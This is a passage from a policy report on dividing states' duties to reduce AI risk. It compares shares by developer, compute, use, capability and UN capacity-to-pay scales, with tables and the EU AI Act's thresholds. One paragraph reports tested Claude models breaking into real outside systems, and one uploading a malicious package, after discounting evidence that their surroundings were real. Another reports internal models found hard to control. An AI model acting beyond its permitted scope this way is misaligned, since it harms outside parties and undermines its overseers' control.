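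The data set covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and coverage is uneven. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, 10% of Amazon Web Services' and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues believe the split between countries is broadly representative, because they could check it against other data, but they warn that adding a single system can significantly change the overall distribution.

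China is the largest uncertainty. Official announcements there often omit the type and number of chips, and in 2022 the country stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the main international ranking. The data set includes only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Chinese firms may also have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, which their owners have reason to conceal. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the data set still covers 10 to 20% of Chinese performance, about the same proportion as elsewhere, but this depends on another firm's estimate of the Chinese total. They also don't know whether the peak in China's share, at about 40% in early 2022, was real.

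The comparison also depends on the unit. In 16-bit arithmetic, long the standard for training, American systems in the data set have about five times the performance of Chinese ones. Pilz and colleagues also convert performance into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100, using the fastest number format that each system supports. By that measure, the American total is 850,000 and the Chinese total is 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. A treaty that used compute to set shares would have to specify the number format. Neither ratio is a good measure of the capacity to run finished models, which depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory.

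*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) measures electrical capacity instead. It identified 13.8 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity worldwide in 2024, 67% of it in the United States. If companies carry out their published plans, the total would reach 48.5 gigawatts in 2030, with 73% in the United States, 5% in China and 3% in the United Kingdom.

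Xie and colleagues started from an inventory of 9,946 data centres of all kinds. They examined 451 likely AI sites and found specific public evidence of AI hardware, workloads or purpose-built infrastructure at 181. They then used a statistical model to identify features that distinguish such sites, such as dense racks and liquid cooling, and used the results to find others. Borderline sites count only in part. The AI total excludes sites with too little evidence, but the researchers class these as unresolved rather than as non-AI.

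This method is more careful than counting buildings. The Next Web reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, but many of those store files or stream films, and Xie and colleagues expect AI sites to make up only 4% of the facilities they identified in 2030. The method still depends on what operators and governments publish. China's 5% is suspiciously low next to the 15% in the earlier data set, especially since less efficient chips need more power for the same work. Missing announcements probably explain part of the difference. The 2030 figures also depend on companies building what they have announced, which shortages of grid connections may prevent.

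### A data centre in Abu Dhabi

Pilz and colleagues point out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who owns it or who uses it. For example, the Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates is part of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the plan its partners announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds it, the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and customers in other countries can use it over the internet.

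A count by location would assign the whole campus to the Emirates. At five gigawatts, it would exceed the combined capacity that Xie and colleagues expect in China and the United Kingdom in 2030. A count by operator would assign much of it to the United States, and a count by remote use would divide it among many countries. Depending on the method, the Emirates could be a minor participant or the second-largest holder of AI compute.

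The United States also has some control over the campus, although it doesn't own the land. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that the project depends on American chips and says that the Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The Emirati government could close the campus, and the American government could refuse to supply the next generation of chips. If shares of the duty depend on control, both states arguably bear some responsibility.

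Remote access makes leakage easy because a data centre's customers can leave quickly, even though the centre itself is expensive to move. If Norway required the operator to report every large training run, the London company could rent machines in Abu Dhabi instead without moving its staff. Norway's share would then fall if the measure counted use, but stay the same if it counted capacity, even while the machines stood idle.

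A developer can also divide one training run among several host states. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already used chips on more than one campus to train large models, and they expect electricity shortages to make this more common. If each host state examined only runs above a certain size, a company could keep the part in each state below that threshold. Host states would have to exchange records to detect this. The home state could detect it more easily by asking the company for the run's total size.

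### States that supply the chips

In the Norwegian oil case, the Strasbourg court required Norway to estimate the emissions from fuel that other countries would burn. States that supply chips and chip-making machines are in a similar position, since others use their exports to create a risk. Akimitsu's figures show that there are few such states. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan produces 92% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins them to their memory.

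These suppliers have much more influence than an oil exporter. Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil, and if it stopped, other producers could make up much of the difference. No other company can currently replace ASML. Under the real-prospect test, the Netherlands would therefore find it hard to argue that an export restriction would achieve nothing.

The comparison is weaker for harm. Burning a barrel of oil releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, so Norway can estimate emissions by multiplying barrels by a standard factor. No such factor converts chips into risk, because the same chip may be used to design a pathogen or forecast the weather. The nearest equivalent to Norway's duty would be a duty on a supplier to estimate how much computing power an export will add, where it will go, and what safeguards apply there.

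It is also hard to decide how far down the supply chain to count. China produces about 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal that some chips need, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but few people would say that Congo owes a share of the duty to prevent AI catastrophes. A sensible limit would include only products that have few other uses and that a state can realistically control. ASML's machines fit that description much better than cobalt does. Taiwan raises a separate difficulty because most governments don't recognise it as a state, so it couldn't easily join a treaty that assigned it a share.

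Supplier states already use their position for their own purposes. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022 to slow China's progress in AI. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the danger of such bottlenecks is losing the material, not paying more for it. If a metal makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip only about 1% more expensive, but a chip-maker that can't get the metal has to stop production. An export ban is therefore powerful, but it would be odd to count one as a contribution to safety merely because it weakened a rival. Supplier states seem well able to act, but it is less clear how much they contribute to the risk, so there is a better case for requiring them to license exports carefully than for assigning them a numerical share of the duty to reduce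 AI risk.

### Where the two measures disagree

Applied to the United States and China, the measures give very different results.

| What is counted | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 | 41% | 48% | Akimitsu |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 models | 30 models | The Next Web |
| AI supercomputer performance, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
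| AI data-centre capacity expected in 2030 | 73% | 5% | Xie and colleagues |

China would owe somewhat more than the United States by the first count, but only about a fifth as much by supercomputer performance. Each government could find a respectable data set that puts most of the burden on the other, and China could reduce its share further by publishing less about its machines.

In the invented case, the developer measure assigns the whole model to Britain, because the company is there, while the compute measure assigns all of it to Norway. Weighting the two measures equally would assign half to each country, but equal weights are no more neutral here than in the Climate Action Tracker's method.

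The two governments' powers complement each other better than the two measures do. If the company moves its legal seat out of Britain to escape a licence, Norway can still inspect the machines on its territory. If it rents machines elsewhere to escape Norway's reporting rules, Britain can still demand to know what it is training. The company would have to leave both countries to avoid supervision, which is a good reason to give both governments duties even if nobody can say what percentage each one owes. Switzerland has no share under either measure, although the company's paying customers are there.

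## Counting where AI is used

If AI is counted where people use it, Switzerland gets the whole share in the invented case, because the hospitals, banks and software firms that pay the London company are all Swiss. This applies consumption-based accounting to AI, treating a foreign model like imported steel. No court or treaty has measured a state's part in AI risk this way. The argument for it relies on an analogy with the Swiss climate judgment, and the analogy works much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

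### From imported goods to imported AI

Consumption-based accounting assigns the emissions from making a washing machine in China to Switzerland if a Swiss household buys it. A Swiss bank that subscribes to a British model likewise adds to the demand that makes the model worth building. Switzerland can't inspect the developer's offices or the Norwegian data centre, but it controls its own market. It could keep a model out of hospitals, or demand test results before a power company connects one to its control systems. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires Switzerland to protect people living there, including hospital patients whom a faulty model might harm, wherever the model comes from.

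The patients' residence is legally the strongest part of this argument. In the KlimaSeniorinnen climate case, the applicants' residence gave the Court jurisdiction over the complaint about imported emissions, although the Court never decided whether those emissions made Switzerland responsible. A Swiss patient could probably establish jurisdiction in the same way, but would still have to meet the real-prospect test to win.

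That might be easier for a hospital than for the climate. A model that recommends the wrong dose harms a particular patient in a building that Swiss officials can inspect. The older cases on dangerous activities might cover such harm without climate reasoning or a calculation of Switzerland's share.

### How much of Switzerland's AI comes from abroad

Switzerland's environment office estimates how much of the country's emissions footprint comes from imports, but there seems to be no similar official figure for AI. Available evidence suggests that nearly all the frontier AI used there is foreign. The consultancy EY (2026) surveyed 604 people in Swiss companies and found that 89% used AI in their daily work. Integrated tools such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini were the most widespread, at around 70%.

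Estimates of how many people in Switzerland use AI vary by a factor of two. According to Microsoft data reported in Netzwoche's *Schweiz liegt bei KI-Nutzung über globalem Durchschnitt* (2026), 39.1% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 34.8% at the end of 2025 (Microsoft, 2026). The Federal Statistical Office (BFS) found that 38% of the population used generative AI privately and 31% for work. But the comparison website Comparis (2026) found that 76.1% used chatbots, and Seifert (2026), in *Alter und generative KI-Chatbots*, found 85.7% in an online survey of about 1,000 people. Seifert's survey covered only internet users and counted anyone who had used AI at least once in three months. Only 31% of those users used it almost every day.

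Switzerland does build its own model, Apertus. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and publish its weights, code and training data. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes training the largest version on up to 4,096 chips at a time, whereas xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips that year. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the announcement of version 1.5 (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

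The canton of Ticino uses the Swiss AI model Apertus to translate sensitive documents, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports at least 70 outside deployments and more than four million downloads. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino firm that uses Apertus for its clients, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The Zurich agency Liip has tested the model but has so far not used it in client projects.

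So Switzerland depends on imports even more for frontier AI than for its emissions footprint, about 30% of which comes from domestic sources. Switzerland also exports AI. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, and a consumption account would count that use under Singapore and its neighbours rather than Switzerland.

### What the Court's reasoning would require of Switzerland

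The Court thought imports made up too much of Switzerland's emissions footprint to leave out. If foreign companies supply almost all the frontier AI in Swiss offices and hospitals, an assessment of Swiss AI policy that looked only at Apertus and Swiss data centres would miss even more than a climate assessment that ignored imports. A court might be able to consider imported AI even if the claimant didn't raise it. Vidigal's *International Trade and “Embedded Emissions” after KlimaSeniorinnen* notes that the judges considered themselves free to clarify the facts about imports on their own initiative.

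But the Court's reservation in paragraph 283 would also apply, so the judgment supports only a modest duty. Switzerland would have to know which foreign models its hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, assess what could go wrong, and explain how its policy deals with that. The Norwegian oil judgment also supports such a duty, since it required an assessment before the state authorises a dangerous activity. A canton could assess a foreign model before letting a public hospital rely on it.

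A duty to restrict imports would go much further. Vidigal's account of trade law implies that if Switzerland acted on such a duty, its rule about dangerous models would have to apply to Swiss models as well as American ones. Switzerland could meet this requirement by setting a capability or compute threshold, but exporting countries might become suspicious if the threshold were just high enough to exempt Apertus, a Swiss model.

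Vidigal also asks whether Switzerland could join a "climate club" with the European Union and others, whose members would exempt one another from carbon charges because their rules are similar. The equivalent for AI would be for Switzerland to admit any model that meets the EU's requirements. This would save Switzerland the cost of testing frontier models itself, and developers would be less likely to leave the Swiss market over requirements they already had to meet elsewhere.

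### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act is the best existing example of regulating AI based on where it is used. Under Article 2, it applies to companies that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever they are established. It also covers companies outside the Union if their systems' output is used in the Union. Article 54 generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union whom regulators can deal with.

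Under Article 53, all providers of general-purpose models must meet transparency and copyright rules, with some exemptions for open models. Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

Article 51 defines which models those are. As *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two thirds of the threshold. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and meet the separate definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). On that reading, the provider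 of a model above the threshold could in principle still argue that the model lacks the effects on the Union that the definition requires.

The number of users also matters. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and one of the criteria in Annex XIII is the model's reach in the European market. The Act presumes a high impact on that market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. European law therefore treats use as evidence of danger, but only to decide the company's duties. Wider use in France than in Estonia doesn't give France a greater duty.

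The Act's duties start at different times, and a 2026 amendment delayed some of them. Prabhakar and colleagues identify the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744. The new dates below come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to ensure that staff understand the AI they work with |
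| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers |
| December 2026 | A ban on apps that make fake nude images, which the amendment added |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

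The delay mainly affects rules for particular uses of AI, such as in a power grid or a medical device, and these are the uses a user state can control most. It doesn't affect the duties on frontier developers.

The Act also influences developers in countries it doesn't bind. Switzerland isn't in the Union, but according to EPFL's *Apertus* page, the team took the Act's transparency duties into account. This is weak evidence about companies in California, since a public Swiss project has strong reasons to follow the rules of its largest neighbour.

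### Users, conversations and spending

The main sources on AI use count different things. Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI at all, by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population aged 15 to 64. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

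By this measure the world average was 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore, Ireland, France and Norway. Switzerland came 14th, and the United States came 21st with 33.0%, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. In the invented case Norway supplies only buildings and electricity, but the real Norway is one of the heaviest users per person.

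Anthropic counts conversations with its model Claude. *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026) reports that the United States accounted for 21.6% of them in 2025 data, followed by India with 7.2%, while Brazil, Japan and South Korea had 3.7% each. Anthropic also divides each country's share of conversations by its share of the world's working-age population. In Anthropic's February 2026 sample, Australia ranked seventh on this index, behind countries including Switzerland and the United States, with 4.1 times the use expected from its working-age population. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia was first by July, with more than six times the expected use.

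| What is counted | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use generative AI, second quarter of 2026 (Microsoft data) | 33.0%, 21st | 39.1%, 14th |
| Share of the world's users (rough calculation from the same data) | about 7% | about 0.2% |
| Share of Claude conversations, 2025 (Anthropic data) | 21.6%, 1st | below the top five |
| Claude conversations relative to population, February 2026 (Anthropic data) | in the top six | in the top six |

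The calculation of world shares assumes about 5.3 billion people of working age, of whom roughly a billion use AI. About 2.3 million of those users live in Switzerland. That is 0.2% of all users, about twice Switzerland's share of world population. The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of use in the table but less than 1% of the world's users.

Counting Claude conversations instead of people triples the American share, partly because Claude is an American product whose customers may differ from AI users in general. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a count of conversations would assign almost nothing to one of the world's two largest developers of AI. Microsoft's coverage of China is also limited, so neither source gives a reliable Chinese share, which is a serious gap in a measure for dividing a global duty.

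Neither source counts spending, although that would be the closest equivalent to demand for steel. Microsoft's measure counts a programmer who runs an AI agent all day the same as someone who asks for a recipe once a month. Many people also pay nothing. Spending is hard to use as a measure too, because prices change very fast. Prabhakar and colleagues report that the price of an answer of the same quality fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. If duties were based on spending, a country could therefore use far more AI each year while its spending and its share of the duty fell.

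Counting use would tend to put more of the burden on states that can afford it, which is an advantage. AI use averages 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and Anthropic (2026) finds that income per head explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries. But this advantage is a side effect, and it may not last if cheap models spread. If capacity to pay is the reason for giving rich states a larger share, dividing the duty by income would be simpler.

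### Why one more user adds little danger

The main problem with the analogy is that demand affects steel and AI differently. Each extra tonne of imported steel has to be produced, which adds emissions. But a developer trains a model once, and a new customer in Zurich then barely changes what the model can do or who else can misuse it. If all 2.3 million Swiss users stopped tomorrow, a person looking for help with a biological weapon could still open an account in another country.

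For some harms, use is a sensible measure. If a model gives bad medical advice in one conversation out of a million, twice as many conversations will produce about twice as much bad advice. A country whose banks all rely on one model also has more to lose when that model fails than a country where hardly anyone uses it. These harms mostly fall where the model is used, so the state that carries the risk is also the one able to reduce it. The danger of one catastrophic misuse grows much less predictably with use, because it depends on whether a few people with bad intentions get access, and office work in Switzerland has little effect on that.

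AI can also do harm before anyone buys it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The harm came from the developer's own testing, so counting customers would not have assigned any of it to a user state.

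A growing part of the risk may come from models that are never sold. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown these models to be hard to control. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A strict consumption account could treat the developer as the user of such a model, but it would then assign the whole share for that model to the United States, just as a count by developer would.

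The AI Act has much the same gap. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential for serving customers and don't affect people's rights. Article 52 covers some of the period before release, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the compute threshold. But a company that never intended to sell the model in Europe would probably argue that this duty doesn't apply either.

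A state that banned every AI model would have a share of zero on any usage count, but it would still be exposed to AI risk. An engineered pathogen could cross its border, and foreign hackers could use AI to attack its power grid. The state would still have positive obligations to its own residents, because those obligations depend on the threat residents face, not on how many of them use AI. The obligations might include securing the grid and preparing hospitals for an epidemic.

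### Whether customers give a state leverage

The best reply is that customers pay for the next model. One more Swiss subscription doesn't make an existing model more dangerous, but years of subscriptions help a developer train a stronger one, so over a longer period AI looks more like steel. This is partly right, but investors also fund developers. Prabhakar and colleagues put global corporate investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI were still persuading most companies to try their products. Investors presumably expect future customers, including Swiss ones, to repay them. But if they are willing to pay years in advance, a fall in demand from one small country will hardly delay the next training run.

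A user state might still influence developers by setting conditions for access to its market. The Union has had some success with this. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and the safety tests a company runs for European regulators also benefit people elsewhere. Meta refused to sign. A year earlier it had withheld its multimodal Llama models from the Union, citing regulatory uncertainty, so even access to a market of 450 million people isn't always enough to get a developer to accept the Union's terms. With 0.2% of the world's users, Switzerland would have very little influence alone, which is another reason for it to work with the Union.

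Models with public weights weaken this leverage further, because people can download a model even if its developer never enters the market. These models are also close to the frontier. Netzwoche reports that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored higher on a widely used index in July 2026 than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had in March. A Swiss import rule would do little to stop someone running such a model on rented machines abroad. A rule for Swiss hospitals or power companies would work better, because it binds the organisation using the model and doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

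## Counting by capability, and the four measures compared

A state's part in AI risk could also depend on what the AI systems under its control can do. The most capable models are probably the most likely to help someone design a pathogen or to escape their developer's control, so a state with more of that capability would bear more of the duty. No court or treaty measures shares this way either.

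"Capability" can mean two things here. A state's *capability share* is the part of the world's frontier AI capability in systems under its jurisdiction, and it roughly measures how much danger the state might have to answer for. Its *capacity to act*, which climate law calls "respective capabilities", is the money, expertise and legal power it has to reduce risk from any source.

Switzerland has hardly any capability share because its own model, Apertus, is not at the frontier. But it has plenty of capacity, with 0.1% of the world's people and a 1% share of payments to the UN's regular budget. The opposite could happen if a poor country with cheap hydroelectric power let an American company run its best model in a huge data centre there. The country's capability share would be large if counted by location, although its government might not employ anyone who could inspect the model.

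The two ideas overlap because AI can also reduce risk. A strong model can find security flaws before attackers do. The Rio Declaration linked developed countries' responsibility partly to the "technologies and financial resources they command", so American AI could increase the American share twice, first because it creates danger and again because it can help reduce it. Rajamani notes that the International Court of Justice expects each state to use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent environmental harm. If the same standard applied to AI, other states could ask why the United States had not used its best models for defence.

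### Why test scores don't add up to a national total

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and tests on a single scale. In simplified form:

expected test score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Only the difference between c and d matters, so adding 100 points to every c and every d would not change any prediction. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a scale, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

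Shares can only be calculated on a scale with a true zero, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and this index has none. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. If each model stood for its country, the United States would have 51% of their combined score and China 49%. The method allows 100 to be subtracted from both scores, which makes the split 53 to 47. Subtracting 150 makes it 85 to 15, even though the gap between the models is still 7.8 points. Adding up the scores of several models doesn't solve the problem, because two copies of GPT-4 from 2023, at 126 each, would have a higher total than GPT-5.5 Pro.

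Gaps between models are more meaningful, but their apparent size depends on the unit. Stanford HAI considers the gap between the top American and Chinese models almost closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

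Epoch AI also found that the best closed models led the best models with public weights by an average of eight points in 2026. When it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. On that basis, a model eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long. Converting points into months is no more reliable. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, so an eight-point gap should equal about seven months. But it puts the actual lag since January 2026 at four months, perhaps because progress has sped up.

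The choice of tests also affects the result. *How far behind are open models?* compares models with public weights and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can optimise for well-known tests, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Public indexes also leave out the unreleased models of American companies, so they probably understate the American lead.

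A state's capability depends on both how good its models are and how many copies it can run. One could measure it by multiplying each state's compute by a factor that falls the further its models lag behind the best. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model loses half its value for every year it lags. American data centres run the leading models, so their factor is 1. Everyone else can at least run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has public weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that this model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, which gives a factor of 0.5^(93/365), or 0.84.

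With the compute shares of March 2025, this *capability-weighted compute* gives the United States 78% instead of 75%, and China 13% instead of 15%. If a model lost half its value every three months, the figures would be 86% and 8%. Nobody has a good way to choose between these rates. The calculation also leaves out American models running in foreign data centres. Including them would bring the result even closer to a plain count of compute.

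### A threshold instead of a share

A threshold avoids the problem of adding up scores. Every state with a system above a certain score would owe the same duties, such as testing the system and warning other governments about it. But a tiny difference in score then decides whether a model counts. If the threshold were 150, which is GPT-5's score, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 would have just missed it in April 2026 with 149.94. Kimi K2.6 would have passed it 13 days later. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for both models include 150, so a government could contest either result.

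Another index could give a different answer. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, and both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 53. A threshold of 54 would have covered Kimi, a Chinese model, but missed the leading models of OpenAI and Google. A general score can also miss specialised models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model can be very capable in its own field and still score low, which might be true of one that designs proteins. Separate thresholds for biology and hacking would make more sense, and Epoch AI already calculates a separate index for cyber capabilities.

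Public weights create a bigger problem for a fixed threshold. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by April 2026 anyone with enough hardware could download and run Kimi K2.6, which scored higher. So a fixed threshold would soon cover almost every state with a suitable data centre, including Norway and Switzerland. A threshold that moves with the frontier would cover fewer states, and at its strictest only the United States, where Epoch AI places every frontier model since 2023. But a model that could help build a pathogen when it was released can still do so after a better model comes out.

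If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, other states may have three or four months before a model with public weights can match it. If the developer's home state tells them, they can use that time to fix software or restrict orders of synthetic DNA. Capability therefore seems more useful for deciding when a duty begins than for setting each state's share of it.

### Capacity to act and the United Nations scale

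National income is the obvious starting point for measuring capacity to act, and states have already agreed on a way to turn it into shares. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each member must pay from 2025 to 2027, "broadly according to capacity to pay". The scale is binding for the UN's budget, but using it for AI is only this report's suggestion.

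The UN Committee on Contributions, in its *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024), explains the calculation, which in outline has five steps:

1. Average each state's gross national income over three years and over six, convert it to dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and calculate the state's share of the world total.
2. Deduct 12.5% of the external debt of poorer borrowers, on the assumption that they repay it over eight years.
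3. If a state's income per head is below the world average, which was about $11,900 in the three-year period, reduce its share by 80% of the shortfall. A state with a fifth of the average income gets a 64% discount, and states above the average make up the difference.
4. Apply the limits. Nobody pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.
5. Average the results for the two periods.

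Switzerland earns 0.817% of world income. The discounts other states receive for debt and low income raise its share to 0.979%. Its final share is 1.029%, mainly because other states have to cover what the ceiling saves the United States.

| State | Share of world income | UN rate, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976% | 22.000% |
| China | 18.448% | 20.004% |
| United Kingdom | 3.170% | 3.991% |
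| France | 3.064% | 3.858% |
| Switzerland | 0.817% | 1.029% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.456% | 0.574% |

The ceiling is a political compromise and does not reflect capacity. Without it, the United States would pay 25.3%. Some members of the Committee think the method gives too little weight to income per head. Their objection is reasonable if capacity means how easily a country can spare the money, since a large, fairly poor country can have a high total income.

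The UN also has a precedent for combining a state's means with its role. The five permanent members of the Security Council pay about 19% more towards peacekeeping than towards the regular budget. The UN lists 2025 peacekeeping rates of 26.2% for the United States and 23.8% for China. An AI agreement could add a surcharge for states with frontier developers. Other organisations, such as the World Health Organization, reuse the UN scale. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that the new rates raise China's share of WHO fees from 15% to 20%. Reusing an existing scale would at least spare governments from negotiating a new one.

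A good formula doesn't guarantee that states will pay, and the state with the highest rate can cause the largest shortfall by not paying. The UN has been short of money since at least 2019, and the Congressional Research Service reports in *The United States and United Nations Reform* that the Secretary-General blamed late or missing contributions, particularly from the United States.

Income also leaves out expertise and legal power. Prabhakar and colleagues compare countries' compute, economies and AI talent but choose not to combine them into one index. They note that the size of an economy does not show how much its government spends on AI, and that sources define AI jobs differently. The UN scale would be a sensible way to split the cost of an international testing institute. It is less useful for dividing the work of supervising developers, because Switzerland could pay for more inspectors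 but could not order a company in London to stop a training run.

### Six states in one table

A state's combined share is the sum of its percentages on the measures, each multiplied by that measure's weight. The weights must total 100%. The table below gives the inputs. An "e" marks an estimate, and an "m" marks a number filled in for a missing value so that the calculation can run.

| State | Developers | Compute | Use | Capability | Capacity |
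|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41 | 75 | 7 e | 78 e | 22.0 |
| China | 48 | 15 | 18 m | 13 e | 20.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 m | 3 e | 2 e | 2.6 e | 4.0 |
| France | 1 m | 1 m | 2 e | 0.9 m | 3.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 m | 1 m | 0.7 e | 0.9 m | 0.6 |
| Switzerland | 1 m | 1 m | 0.2 e | 0.9 m | 1.0 |

All figures are percentages of the world total. The developer column uses Akimitsu's count of frontier models released in 2025, which groups all countries other than the United States and China together, with 10% of the models. The compute column uses the supercomputer shares from Pilz and colleagues, except for the British figure, which is a forecast for 2030 by Xie and colleagues. In both columns, 1% is a placeholder for any country without its own figure, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

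The use column combines Microsoft's data with the assumptions that about 40% of working-age people in Britain and 45% in France use AI, and that China's rate equals the world average. The capability column shows capability-weighted compute at the slower discount rate, and the capacity column shows the UN rate. Only 10 of the 30 entries are published figures.

| State | Equal weights (20% each) | Developers 60%, others 10% | Capacity 60%, others 10% |
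|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44.6 | 42.8 | 33.3 |
| China | 22.8 | 35.4 | 21.4 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| France | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Switzerland | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the second set of weights, China's share is 0.6 × 48 + 0.1 × (15 + 18 + 13 + 20), or 35.4%. That is 12.6 percentage points more than with equal weights, the largest change in the table. The American share changes most when capacity has the largest weight, falling by 11.3 points. France's share has the largest proportional change, doubling between the second and third columns.

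The United States and China would prefer the capacity-heavy weights to the developer-heavy ones, because the rest of the world would owe more. States outside the table owe about 17% of the total in the second column and 38% in the third. Most of them have no frontier developer. They could reasonably object that a formula based mainly on income burdens them with a danger that two countries mostly created, much as poorer states object when climate negotiators leave out historical emissions.

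The shares of the Emirates and Switzerland look stable mostly because they rest on the same placeholders. Better data could change them far more than new weights could. If the planned Abu Dhabi campus reached five gigawatts, it would have about 10% of the AI data-centre capacity that Xie and colleagues expect worldwide in 2030. If it also ran the best American models, the Emirates' compute and capability figures would both be around 10%, and the country's share with equal weights would rise from 0.8% to about 4.5%, well above Britain's.

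Britain's share depends heavily on where Google DeepMind is counted. Epoch AI lists the company under both the United States and the United Kingdom in its comparison of American and Chinese models, but only under the United States in its comparison of open and closed models. If ten of the 68 models in the American count were British instead, Britain's share under the developer-heavy weights would triple from 1.8% to 5.4%.

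The measures also overlap because the capability column comes from the compute column, so equal weights in effect give compute 40% of the total. Leaving capability out and giving the other four measures 25% each would cut the American share from 44.6% to 36.3% and raise China's from 22.8% to 25.3%. A negotiator could bring about this change by arguing over which measures belong in the formula, without mentioning the weights.

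### Charging three states for one model

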